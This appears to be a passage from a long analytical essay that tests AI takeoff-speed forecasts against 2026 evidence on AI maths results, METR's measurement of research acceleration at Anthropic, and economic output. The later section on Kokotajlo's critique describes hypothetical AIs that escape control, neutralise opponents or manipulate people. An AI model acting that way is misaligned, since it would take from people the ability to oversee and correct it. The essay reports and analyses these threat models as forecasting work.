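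The strongest evidence for a break comes from unsolved mathematics. Zvi's *AI #189* reports that OpenAI published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in October 2026, using an average of about three hours of computing per problem. In November, physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of an AI-made proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) adds that the 1,147-page written proof had not been released. Later that month, Zvi's *AI #196* reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis and that Google was also producing proofs.

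Even if only some of these results hold up, the change was abrupt for mathematicians. But a theorem is either proved or unproved, so a steadily improving system can suddenly solve many problems when it reaches their level of difficulty. Competing companies also produced these results within about two months, which is hard to explain by a single local discovery. The results are a good example of smooth progress with abrupt effects, which both Yudkowsky and his critics can accept.

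By the end of November 2026, public evidence had not met Shulman's test. Reasoning models came closest, because they changed the slope of the index partly through a new training method. But the change was a bend followed by steady gains, other companies copied the method within months, and the change also relied on more compute, which Shulman had excluded.

This evidence modestly favours Shulman and Christiano over Yudkowsky on how smoothly AI improves. The three years for which Yudkowsky made no prediction ended just as OpenAI released o1-mini, so each further year of smooth progress should count a little more against his view. The public record is still compatible with a breakthrough in the final months before superintelligence.

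The index also detects broad kinks better than narrow ones, because it averages many tests and a sudden gain in one skill could be hard to see in the average. A core of general ability like the one Yudkowsky describes should raise scores on most tests at once, which the index is well suited to detect, provided that scores aren't already near the maximum and the developer releases the model.

### What outsiders cannot see

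Public scores show when a company released a model, not when it made a discovery. Scores can jump because a company put a year of small improvements into one release, or rise smoothly because it released a breakthrough in stages. Zvi accepts that public models alone could fit a single step up at Mythos with no other change of pace, but argues that unreleased models rule this out.

Restrictions on testing also leave gaps in the data. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's data retention rules would have exposed ARC Prize's private questions. Fable 5 also refused to answer some questions on other tests, and its ranking depended on whether the evaluators let Claude Opus 4.8 answer them or counted them as failures. For a similar reason, when OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, Astra's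 score covered 122 tasks and Fable's only 113.

Scores can also miss falling costs. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a gain of only 5.2 points over GPT-6 Astra on that test, but at less than a third of the cost. A graph of top scores would show a small gain, even though a company could now run three times as many AI workers on the same budget. Those extra workers could matter more to a feedback loop in AI research than the higher score.

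Most of all, outsiders can't separate the effects of compute, data and algorithms, so they can't tell whether a sudden gain came from spending or from an idea. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures showing how the perplexity of its base models had improved over time. Zvi's *AI #197* describes OpenAI's proposal to use them to track progress. Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average loss, so a kink in one would appear in the other. These figures are much closer to the evidence Shulman asked for than any benchmark score is. Applying his test would also require the compute behind each model, separate curves for programming and mathematics, and similar figures from OpenAI's competitors.

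## Data from inside AI companies: is AI speeding up its own development

Only someone with access to a company's records can tell whether its models are improving faster because of extra compute, new staff or help from AI. In 2026 METR got such access at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, algorithms, staff numbers and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

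METR is highly uncertain about this figure and would not be surprised if the true one were closer to 1.3 or 3. Most but not all of the team accepted the estimate. They had not expected to find a clear acceleration, because research has diminishing returns and AI progress depends heavily on growth in compute. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one team member, who declined it.

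### A steeper line on Anthropic's index

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen by about 29 points a year, up from about 15, which is 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's plainer summary that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two years.

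Part of this evidence comes from three unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models, codenamed Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October 2026. METR dated models by when most employees could use them, which puts released and unreleased models on the same timeline. Anthropic had already estimated a 1.7-fold acceleration in its technical report for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

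The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The lower figure is close to that of the public index, where the best score has risen about a third faster since GPT-5 than it did before.

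The result also depends on the baseline. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a more typical pace for that period was 18 points a year instead of 15, the same recent progress would be an acceleration of 1.6 times.

### Compute, hiring or AI?

METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute in each area and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute was already growing before October 2025, and steady growth would help keep the index rising at a steady rate. Compute would have had to start growing faster to explain a steeper line. The acceleration still required compute, because AI agents that write code and run experiments need chips.

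METR guesses that AI causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about recursive self-improvement, Rodriguez explains why METR considers AI a better explanation for the acceleration than a burst of hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough. Any of these could have started the acceleration, but none explains why it has lasted. This argument is stronger against a single breakthrough than against hiring, because a company can keep adding staff. METR also had staffing figures, but readers can't check how it interpreted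 them.

The full assessment was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. METR says the public must therefore rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

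Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the exact causes would reveal commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report of Anthropic's own analysis within weeks. His reason for the secrecy is plausible, but the redactions leave the 80 per cent figure as an informed guess that outsiders cannot reproduce.

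### What staff say about their own speed

In an informal Slack poll in October, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. In another poll a few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treats the answers as very weak evidence.

Even an accurate figure for individual productivity would overstate the effect on the company, because some of the extra work would be duplicated. With λ at 0.6, a twelvefold increase in research effort makes progress about 4.4 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes only 3.2 times the effort. Waiting for training runs and competing for chips would reduce the company's gain further.

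*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, discusses what an earlier claim of fourfold productivity could mean. Read literally, the claim means that Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up to have every technical employee work four times as fast, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research considered a gain that large very unlikely.

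METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its review of the company's February risk report. It objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. That survey was supposed to show that AI could not yet automate research, but the same weaknesses matter just as much when a survey seems to show a huge acceleration.

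Answers to a separate METR survey varied greatly with the wording. Respondents' median estimate of the increase in their speed was 3 times, but their median estimates for the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Someone can finish three times as many tasks without tripling the value of their work if the extra tasks are ones nobody would have bothered to do before.

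The amount of code merged is a more objective measure, but not a much better one. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. But Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if each line of code is as useful as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers.

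To illustrate such an inference, suppose research output is proportional to code^(1/3) × other work^(2/3). Eight times as much code then doubles output, because the cube root of eight is two. If each new line is worth only half as much as an old one, output rises to only about 1.6 times its original level. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion, and the assumption about code quality is a good reason to doubt it.

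### Anthropic's threshold and its automation index

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it as two conditions. Overall progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than more compute or other inputs, is the cause.

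In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) notes that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer registered further improvement. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of two and considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

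According to Zvi, the September technical report for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

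These statements conflict less than they seem to. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate, so AI would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Anthropic could therefore deny that AI had doubled the speed of its research while METR found that overall progress had doubled. But the policy compares overall progress with the past and requires only that AI be a plausible cause.

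Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the work Claude does, but not how fast the work goes. Anthropic reported in September that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision had risen from below 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Naam adds that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the tasks but completed none autonomously. The ratings could be biased because Anthropic used its own models to make them.

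Even if the 26 per cent of a research programme that Claude leads took no time at all, the whole programme would be only about 35 per cent faster. Most of a twofold acceleration would have to come from tasks on which people and AI work together. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, with some early signs of autonomous contributions.

Zvi quotes Todd's extrapolation of the index, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to automating it by the end of that year. The extrapolation is based on a few months of growth from almost nothing. It would fail if the remaining work is much harder to hand over to Claude than the first quarter was.

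Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded on 76 per cent of the company's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Tom's Hardware notes that all such figures are unaudited and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public. Rapid progress may attract investors, but admitting that it has crossed its threshold would commit Anthropic to stricter security and monitoring, so the company has reasons both to overstate and to understate its progress.

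### OpenAI's research tasks

Data from OpenAI suggest that AI is much further from doing research on its own than benchmarks imply, as Naam argues. The company recorded how often its models finished real research tasks with and without human help. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help 86 per cent of the time. Their 80 per cent time horizon, meaning how long a person would need for tasks the models finish 80 per cent of the time, was roughly 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and July was no better than the average.

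Naam estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's July model, would have a horizon of about four hours on METR's benchmark tasks, 16 times the horizon in OpenAI's own work. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of an intelligence explosion, had forecast 11 hours for July 2026, 44 times the horizon in OpenAI's work. Naam acknowledges that the tasks are different but thinks the gap is too large for that to be the whole explanation.

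An 86 per cent success rate is less impressive when tasks depend on one another. If a person had to correct each failure, a model would finish a project of ten such tasks without help only about 22 per cent of the time, and a project of 20 tasks about 5 per cent of the time. Research projects contain many more steps, so this is good evidence that OpenAI was nowhere near full automation in July.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam extends the comparison to October and adds data from Google. He finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's results would predict, so the gap widened. He uses little data from Anthropic because the company has not published equally detailed figures.

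This doesn't necessarily mean the models are improving slowly, because people choose which tasks to give an AI and when to step in. As models improve, staff may give them messier problems, which could keep the measured horizon flat. Benchmarks avoid this problem because their tasks stay the same, but they favour work with clear answers. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

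The OpenAI data are also compatible with METR's finding at Anthropic, because an assistant that needs correcting on one short task in seven can still save a great deal of time if someone is there to correct it. METR's figures are evidence about how much AI already helps the people running the research, and OpenAI's are evidence about how soon AI could run it without them.

### Naam's case for a weak loop

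Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve AI and expects very rapid progress, but he argues that this help alone does not produce an explosion. He distinguishes five types of self-improvement, from tools that make researchers more productive, through systems with increasing autonomy but diminishing returns, to a runaway loop. He sees the first two types today and expects autonomous self-improvement eventually. But he doubts that even full autonomy would lead to a runaway loop without a major conceptual breakthrough, because each advance makes further advances harder to find.

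He calculates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. A simple model shows what that would mean. Suppose that an improvement of one unit enables researchers to find a further *s* units, which lead to *s*² more, and so on. If *s* is below one, the total is:

1 + *s* + *s*² + ... = 1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

| Loop strength (*s*) | Total improvement from one unit | Basis for the strength |
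|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | Naam, if the loop must be ten times stronger |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | Naam, if it must be five times stronger |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | METR's guesses about the pace and AI's share |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | Calibration by Cunningham and colleagues |
| 1 or more | No limit | Self-sustaining |

Naam's figures imply that the loop would add only 11 to 25 per cent to progress from other sources. METR's two guesses imply that AI has added about two-thirds, which would require a strength of about 0.4, well above Naam's range but still far below one. Naam published his calculation in September, two months before METR's assessment, and said that he could be wrong and that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI.

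The comparison is rough because adopting AI quickly gives a company a burst of faster progress even if the loop is weak. Once everyone uses the tools, the burst fades unless the tools keep improving fast enough. METR's estimate could therefore correspond to a loop weaker than 0.4. A low value in 2026 also would not rule out an explosion once AI can do nearly all of the research.

METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, and it observed no strong diminishing returns. This is evidence, though not strong evidence, against Naam's expectation that rising difficulty will soon slow progress. METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current view. Anthropic redacted much of the analysis, so Naam and other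 sceptics can't examine it.

### Hanson's alternatives

Hanson, who had argued with Yudkowsky about self-improvement in 2008, responded to METR's findings on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He listed other possible explanations for the apparent acceleration: a one-time jump, saturated benchmarks, gaming of the metrics, and a shift of training compute towards reinforcement learning. He added that the figures might even show diminishing returns to money and hardware.

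A one-time jump is plausible because Claude Mythos Preview was such a large advance on Anthropic's index. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the model's lead over Opus 4.6 into nearly three doublings of the time horizon, from about 12 hours to 87. A line fitted through scores from before and after a jump will look steeper even if the rate of progress is the same in both periods.

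METR thinks the newer unreleased models make a lasting change more likely. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of comments on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits the data quite well. In that case, the acceleration is real but less than twofold. There are only a few models since Mythos, some from the same family, so the data can't distinguish between the two versions with much confidence.

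METR accepts that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which could distort the result by hiding further progress or by exaggerating small differences between high scores. Gaming is harder to dismiss, because developers can train on problems that resemble the tests. METR suggests that Anthropic may do this less than its rivals, but this is only one of two explanations it gives for the lower figure across all developers.

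METR had separate figures for different kinds of training, so it was well placed to notice a shift in how compute was used, but it confidently rules out only faster growth in training compute. A company could also gain temporarily by moving the same amount of compute to a more productive use. That gain would end once the shift was complete, whereas a gain from AI assistance could continue for as long as the assistants improved.

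Hanson's deeper disagreement is about what the tests measure. He compares AI companies to a country that trains its people mainly in mathematics and tries to get rich by selling mathematical advice. Those people might learn other jobs well, but the world needs only a limited amount of mathematics. He expects an explosion in mathematical and coding ability to take decades to spread through the economy, because he doubts it would help AI learn most other tasks much faster. Two of his readers replied that companies and professions need time to adapt to AI, so a delay in the economic gains is weak evidence of how capable AI is.

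METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it doesn't settle whether Hanson is right. But his argument is weaker as an objection to a software explosion, because coding is a large part of AI research.

### What a doubling means for the three forecasts

A twofold acceleration fits Christiano's view that mediocre self-improvement comes before great self-improvement. On tasks that are easy to check, Anthropic may be near the point he described, where AI makes researchers twice as good at improving AI. But Christiano was describing the whole field, and the estimate across all developers is lower, at 1.4 times. A faster pace inside one company also does not show that world output will double over four years before it doubles in a single year.

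METR found that AI helps a lot but can't yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. This is close to what Shulman expected of systems below human level. If METR is right about the cause of the faster pace, the ordinary feedback his forecast relies on is already substantial. Because of redactions, outsiders can't rule out that a secret discovery contributed, though one discovery would not easily explain a faster pace that lasted a year.

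The estimate is harder to reconcile with Yudkowsky's guess that mediocre self-improvement would precede great self-improvement by a month or an hour. According to METR, AI's contribution to Anthropic's research has grown over many months, and AI still contributes mainly through the people who use it. Yudkowsky could still answer that current AI lacks the core of general ability, which the assessment doesn't test. The assessment also shows that a company can have models well ahead of the public ones, so even a smooth acceleration could surprise people outside the company.

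The biggest uncertainty is whether the acceleration compounds, since a single change of slope is consistent with either a pace that keeps increasing or one that stays at twice the old rate. Cotra writes that if it compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. One simple calculation that gives this result assumes the pace doubles each time Anthropic makes as much progress as it used to make in two years. Anthropic last made that much progress in 12 months, so the next round would take six months, the one after that three, and so on, for a total of one year. If the pace instead stays at twice the old rate, Anthropic will make two more years' worth of progress in that year, and there will be no explosion.

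## Economic statistics: does growth move before the critical point

If the acceleration inside AI companies does compound, output statistics might not show it in time. Daniel Kokotajlo raised this problem in a critique of Christiano's criterion. In his view, the date that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He argued that this point could easily come before world output grows noticeably faster, at about 9 per cent a year or more.

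Faster growth and loss of control would both result from AI's abilities, but possibly from different abilities and after different delays. AI products can raise world output only after they have spread through offices, factories and shops in many countries. An AI seeking control would only have to neutralise its opponents, and conquests have sometimes happened faster than better products have captured markets. Kokotajlo also agreed with a reader that some of the crucial activity might never appear in output, because an AI that manipulated people without paying them would leave few transactions to record.

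Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700 European empires ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. Yet world output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and growth did not pick up much until about 1850. Christiano had once described a slow takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, the 150-year gap would shrink to between 18 months and 15 years. Kokotajlo warned against relying heavily on the analogy. An obvious weakness is that ships and guns couldn't do most people's jobs, whereas an AI able to outmanoeuvre governments could presumably do a lot of paid work as well.

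He also described two scenarios in which Christiano's test gives a misleading answer. In the first, useful AI takes several years to deploy, so everyone sees the change coming, but vastly superhuman systems arrive just as the earlier products begin to spread. Growth goes from 3 per cent a year to 300 without a period at 30, and the takeoff counts as fast despite years of warning. In the second, a government requisitions the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AGI is too expensive to transform the economy quickly but clever enough to escape control. Output later doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, so the takeoff counts as slow, although the point of no return came early and suddenly.

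Christiano's answer is recorded only in Kokotajlo's summary of a conversation. He still expected growth to accelerate first, because AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies. Companies could deploy each version and raise output with it in the months or years before a substantially better one existed. A figure from 2026 suggests that customers do adopt new models within months, although an effect on output is much harder to find. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*.

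Kokotajlo would rather judge takeoff by what happens before the point of no return: whether there are warning incidents, how aware people are of the risk, how many rival projects and kinds of AI exist, and how strange the world has become. These are closer to what safety researchers care about, but nobody can measure them as precisely as economic output.

### Output and productivity in 2026

The United States is the natural place to look for an early effect, since most of the leading AI companies are there. Its output grew at an annualised rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026), the fastest pace in three years (Reuters, *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher*).

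An annualised rate is the growth that would result if one quarter's pace lasted a year, so output rose by about 1.1 per cent in those three months. The annualised rate had been 0.2 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 and 2.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Even the first estimate for the third quarter, 3.4 per cent, was the fastest in a year, so the rate in the first quarter of 2026 was lower than that (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). Growth over the four quarters was therefore at most about 2.5 per cent, which is ordinary.

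Much of the summer's strength came from building AI. In the first estimate, investment in information processing equipment rose at an annualised rate of 37.4 per cent and investment in software at 9.6 per cent (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). A data centre counts towards output when it is built, whether or not the AI turns out to be useful. Imported chips add nothing, because statisticians count them as investment and then subtract them as imports. A $100 million data centre containing $60 million of foreign chips therefore adds only $40 million to domestic output. Investment in housing fell by 3.3 per cent, which Rainey attributes to competition from data centres. But rising share prices made richer households wealthier and supported their spending, according to Reuters.

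Output per hour of work is a better measure of what AI contributes once it is running:

| Measure | Growth | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| US output per hour, year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | 2.2% a year since late 2019; 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 |
| UK output per hour, year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.5% | 4.1% in the year to third quarter of 2025 |

US productivity has grown faster since 2019 than it did in the previous decade, according to ANI's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Growth in the most recent year, reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was slightly below the new average. The third quarter was much stronger, at an annualised 3.6 per cent, though Mutikani warns in *US worker productivity surges in third quarter* that quarterly figures are volatile. The later upward revision of US output will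 probably add a few tenths of a point to the annual figure. These figures don't appear to show an acceleration caused by AI, though they don't rule out a small one.

The British figures illustrate how a change in the way statisticians count hours can easily hide an AI effect of a few tenths of a percentage point. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles (2026) explain in *Q3 2026* that the British statistics office has just adopted a new way of estimating hours worked. The old survey recorded more hours than the new method does, so it gave lower productivity growth.

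Christiano's test was 10 per cent growth in world output in a single year, and none of these figures is close to that. The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output. If a boom were confined to the US and the rest of the world kept growing at 3 per cent, the US economy would have to grow by 31 per cent in a year to meet the test.

### Shulman's chip prediction

In 2021 Shulman predicted that the use of AI chips would keep growing at enormous rates and that buyers would get net economic value from them. He pointed out that the stock market already valued the chip designer Nvidia more than twice as highly as Intel, which made sense only if investors expected extraordinary growth.

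He was clearly right about use. Besides the surge in US investment, Anthropic has committed to spending about $900 billion, mostly on computing, with about half of it due before the end of 2030, according to the prospectus described in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Chips have also been scarce. Todd found that the price of renting them, which normally falls by about 30 per cent a year, had risen by 30 per cent in the four months before he wrote.

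Whether buyers of AI gain from it depends on the buyer, but Anthropic's customers seem to think they do. CIOL's *Anthropic Eyes $1.4 Trillion IPO, but Can AI Growth Justify the Cost?* (2026) reports that the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, against $2.55 billion a year earlier. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year with it rose from about 950 to 11,900. Some of them may have moved from rival suppliers, but companies rarely increase their spending this much on something they find useless. They are also getting more for their money. Hürriyet Daily News cites an estimate by Morningstar that the price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance has fallen by 97 per cent since the end of 2024.

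The companies that rent the chips have profited less so far. Anthropic had an operating loss of about $1.3 billion over the nine months, or 4 per cent of its revenue. A year earlier, its operating loss had been twice its revenue. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and then a loss of $567 million in the third, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its commitments due before 2031 average about $106 billion a year, while revenue in October was running at $81 billion a year. Revenue would have to rise only modestly to cover the commitments, though Anthropic has other costs. If growth stopped, the commitments would be ruinous. Google and Amazon are Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and resellers, so disappointing results would hurt all three companies.

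Shulman's prediction has therefore held up well, though the eventual return on the investment is still unknown. This is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky, because he also found heavy chip use plausible in fringe markets such as AI companions. Shulman objected that such a small market was a misleading example, because large technology companies were already using AI in their own software and services. Shulman was right on that point, since Anthropic's growth comes largely from businesses and software development. But software can be a large and profitable market without changing how the rest of the economy makes things.

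### How far revenue is from world output

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from about 145 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third, which is still very high. Over a full year, the second-quarter pace would multiply revenue by about 36 and the third-quarter pace by about 4.7. Todd had asked whether the company would keep growing about tenfold a year or fall back towards OpenAI's rate of three to four times. By autumn its growth was much closer to OpenAI's rate.

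World output was $118 trillion in 2025, according to World Bank figures in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Anthropic's $81 billion is about 0.07 per cent of that. The table shows what would happen if this revenue tripled every year:

| October | Revenue | Share of 2025 world output | Rise in share over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $81 billion | 0.07% | |
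| 2027 | $243 billion | 0.2% | 0.1 points |
| 2028 | $729 billion | 0.6% | 0.4 points |
| 2029 | $2.2 trillion | 1.9% | 1.2 points |
| 2030 | $6.6 trillion | 5.6% | 3.7 points |
| 2031 | $19.7 trillion | 16.7% | 11.1 points |

Revenue would reach a tenth of world output after about four and a half years, in the spring of 2031. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace it would take a little over three years. Doubling the starting figure to allow for other AI companies would bring each date in the table forward by less than eight months.

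If all of this revenue were additional output, the effect on world growth would be too small to notice before about 2029, and growth would pass Christiano's 10 per cent in the last year of the table. The flat statistics of 2026 are therefore to be expected even if AI is on its way to transforming the economy, and are very weak evidence against Christiano.

The forecast dates for AGI are a bigger problem for Christiano's view. Someone who expects human-level AGI in 2028 should expect AI revenue then to be below 1 per cent of world output, unless growth speeds up again. Christiano thought that revenue in the hundreds of billions left the type of takeoff uncertain. In his simple model, a takeoff is slow only if AI output grows no more than about threefold a year. If total AI output kept growing 4.7-fold a year until it matched human output, the takeoff would count as fast, even without any jump.

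Revenue is a rough guide to AI's contribution. It leaves out whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay, as well as the use of open models that anyone can run. At Vercel, a platform that routes requests to different models, open models processed more than half of the text in August, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Revenue can also overstate the contribution, because customers may have cut other spending to pay for AI. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including rivals who train their own models on Claude's answers.

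### Why more code adds little to output

At Anthropic, a large gain in work done has come with smaller gains in results. In the third quarter, its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Mint. Revenue per employee was 4.7 times that of the year before. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they used to. The three figures have different baselines, and revenue depends on much more than code, but the increase in code alone would not have shown how much faster the models were improving.

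The same thing happens outside AI companies. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent, while software releases rose by only 30 per cent. One explanation is Amdahl's law. If programmers write code 2.8 times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, releases rise by 30 per cent when coding was originally about 36 per cent of the work. The rest would be deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and getting approval. Some of the extra activity may also be code that nobody needed. AI could eventually increase releases further by speeding up the remaining steps, but that wouldn't make the unneeded code valuable.

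Even the 30 per cent gain would barely show up in national statistics. Shulman put the US software industry at nearly half a trillion dollars in 2021, which was about 2 per cent of the economy. If the whole industry produced 30 per cent more and each release were as valuable as before, total output would rise by 0.6 per cent, or 0.3 percentage points a year over two years. For a much larger effect, better software would have to raise productivity in the industries that use it, which would first have to change how they work.

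### Hanson on programmers' pay

Hanson sees the lack of visible economic effects as evidence against the claim that AI has made programmers much more productive. If it had, he argues, economists would predict a noticeable rise in the total wages paid to programmers, and no such rise has appeared. He adds that AI companies' revenue from customers has levelled off far below what could justify their spending.

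The claim that revenue is levelling off is wrong, at least for Anthropic. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, more than the $16.3 billion its original prospectus reported for the entire first half of the year (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Its annualized revenue then rose from about $71 billion to $81 billion in October. Hanson's claim that revenue does not yet justify the spending is better supported, since Anthropic's commitments equal about eleven years of revenue at the October rate. But companies sign such contracts because they expect to grow, so the comparison shows how much they are risking without showing that they have misjudged.

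His argument about pay relies on how strongly demand for software responds to its price. Suppose each programmer becomes *m* times as productive, wages per hour stay the same, and the price of software falls in proportion. If ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 per cent, then:

change in programmers' total pay = *m*^(ε − 1)

If productivity doubles, total pay rises by 41 per cent when the elasticity of demand, ε, is 1.5, stays the same when ε is 1, and falls by 29 per cent when ε is 0.5. Flat pay is therefore evidence against a large productivity gain only if demand is clearly elastic. Demand may be elastic, because people tend to find new uses for cheap software, but Hanson doesn't show that it is. Employers may also be paying AI companies for work that they would otherwise have paid programmers to do.

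Timing weakens the argument further. One of Hanson's readers pointed out that AI agents had been obviously useful to programmers for only about a year, and that companies had not yet completed a full cycle of annual reviews and hiring plans since adapting to them. Wages usually change on that cycle. If programmers' total pay is still flat in 2028 while AI writes most code, Hanson's argument will be much stronger, at least for anyone who thinks demand for software is elastic.

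### Three explanations

At least three things could explain why very capable AI has had small aggregate effects. One is that companies need time to adopt it. Steam engines, electric dynamos and computers all required expensive reorganisation, and output can even dip while companies pay for it. Another of Hanson's readers gave an example. An AI might rewrite shared code to run three times as fast, but colleagues may reject the change because they have to understand and trust it first. The number of Anthropic's large customers grew from 950 to 11,900, which suggests that adoption is moving quickly, but from a very low base.

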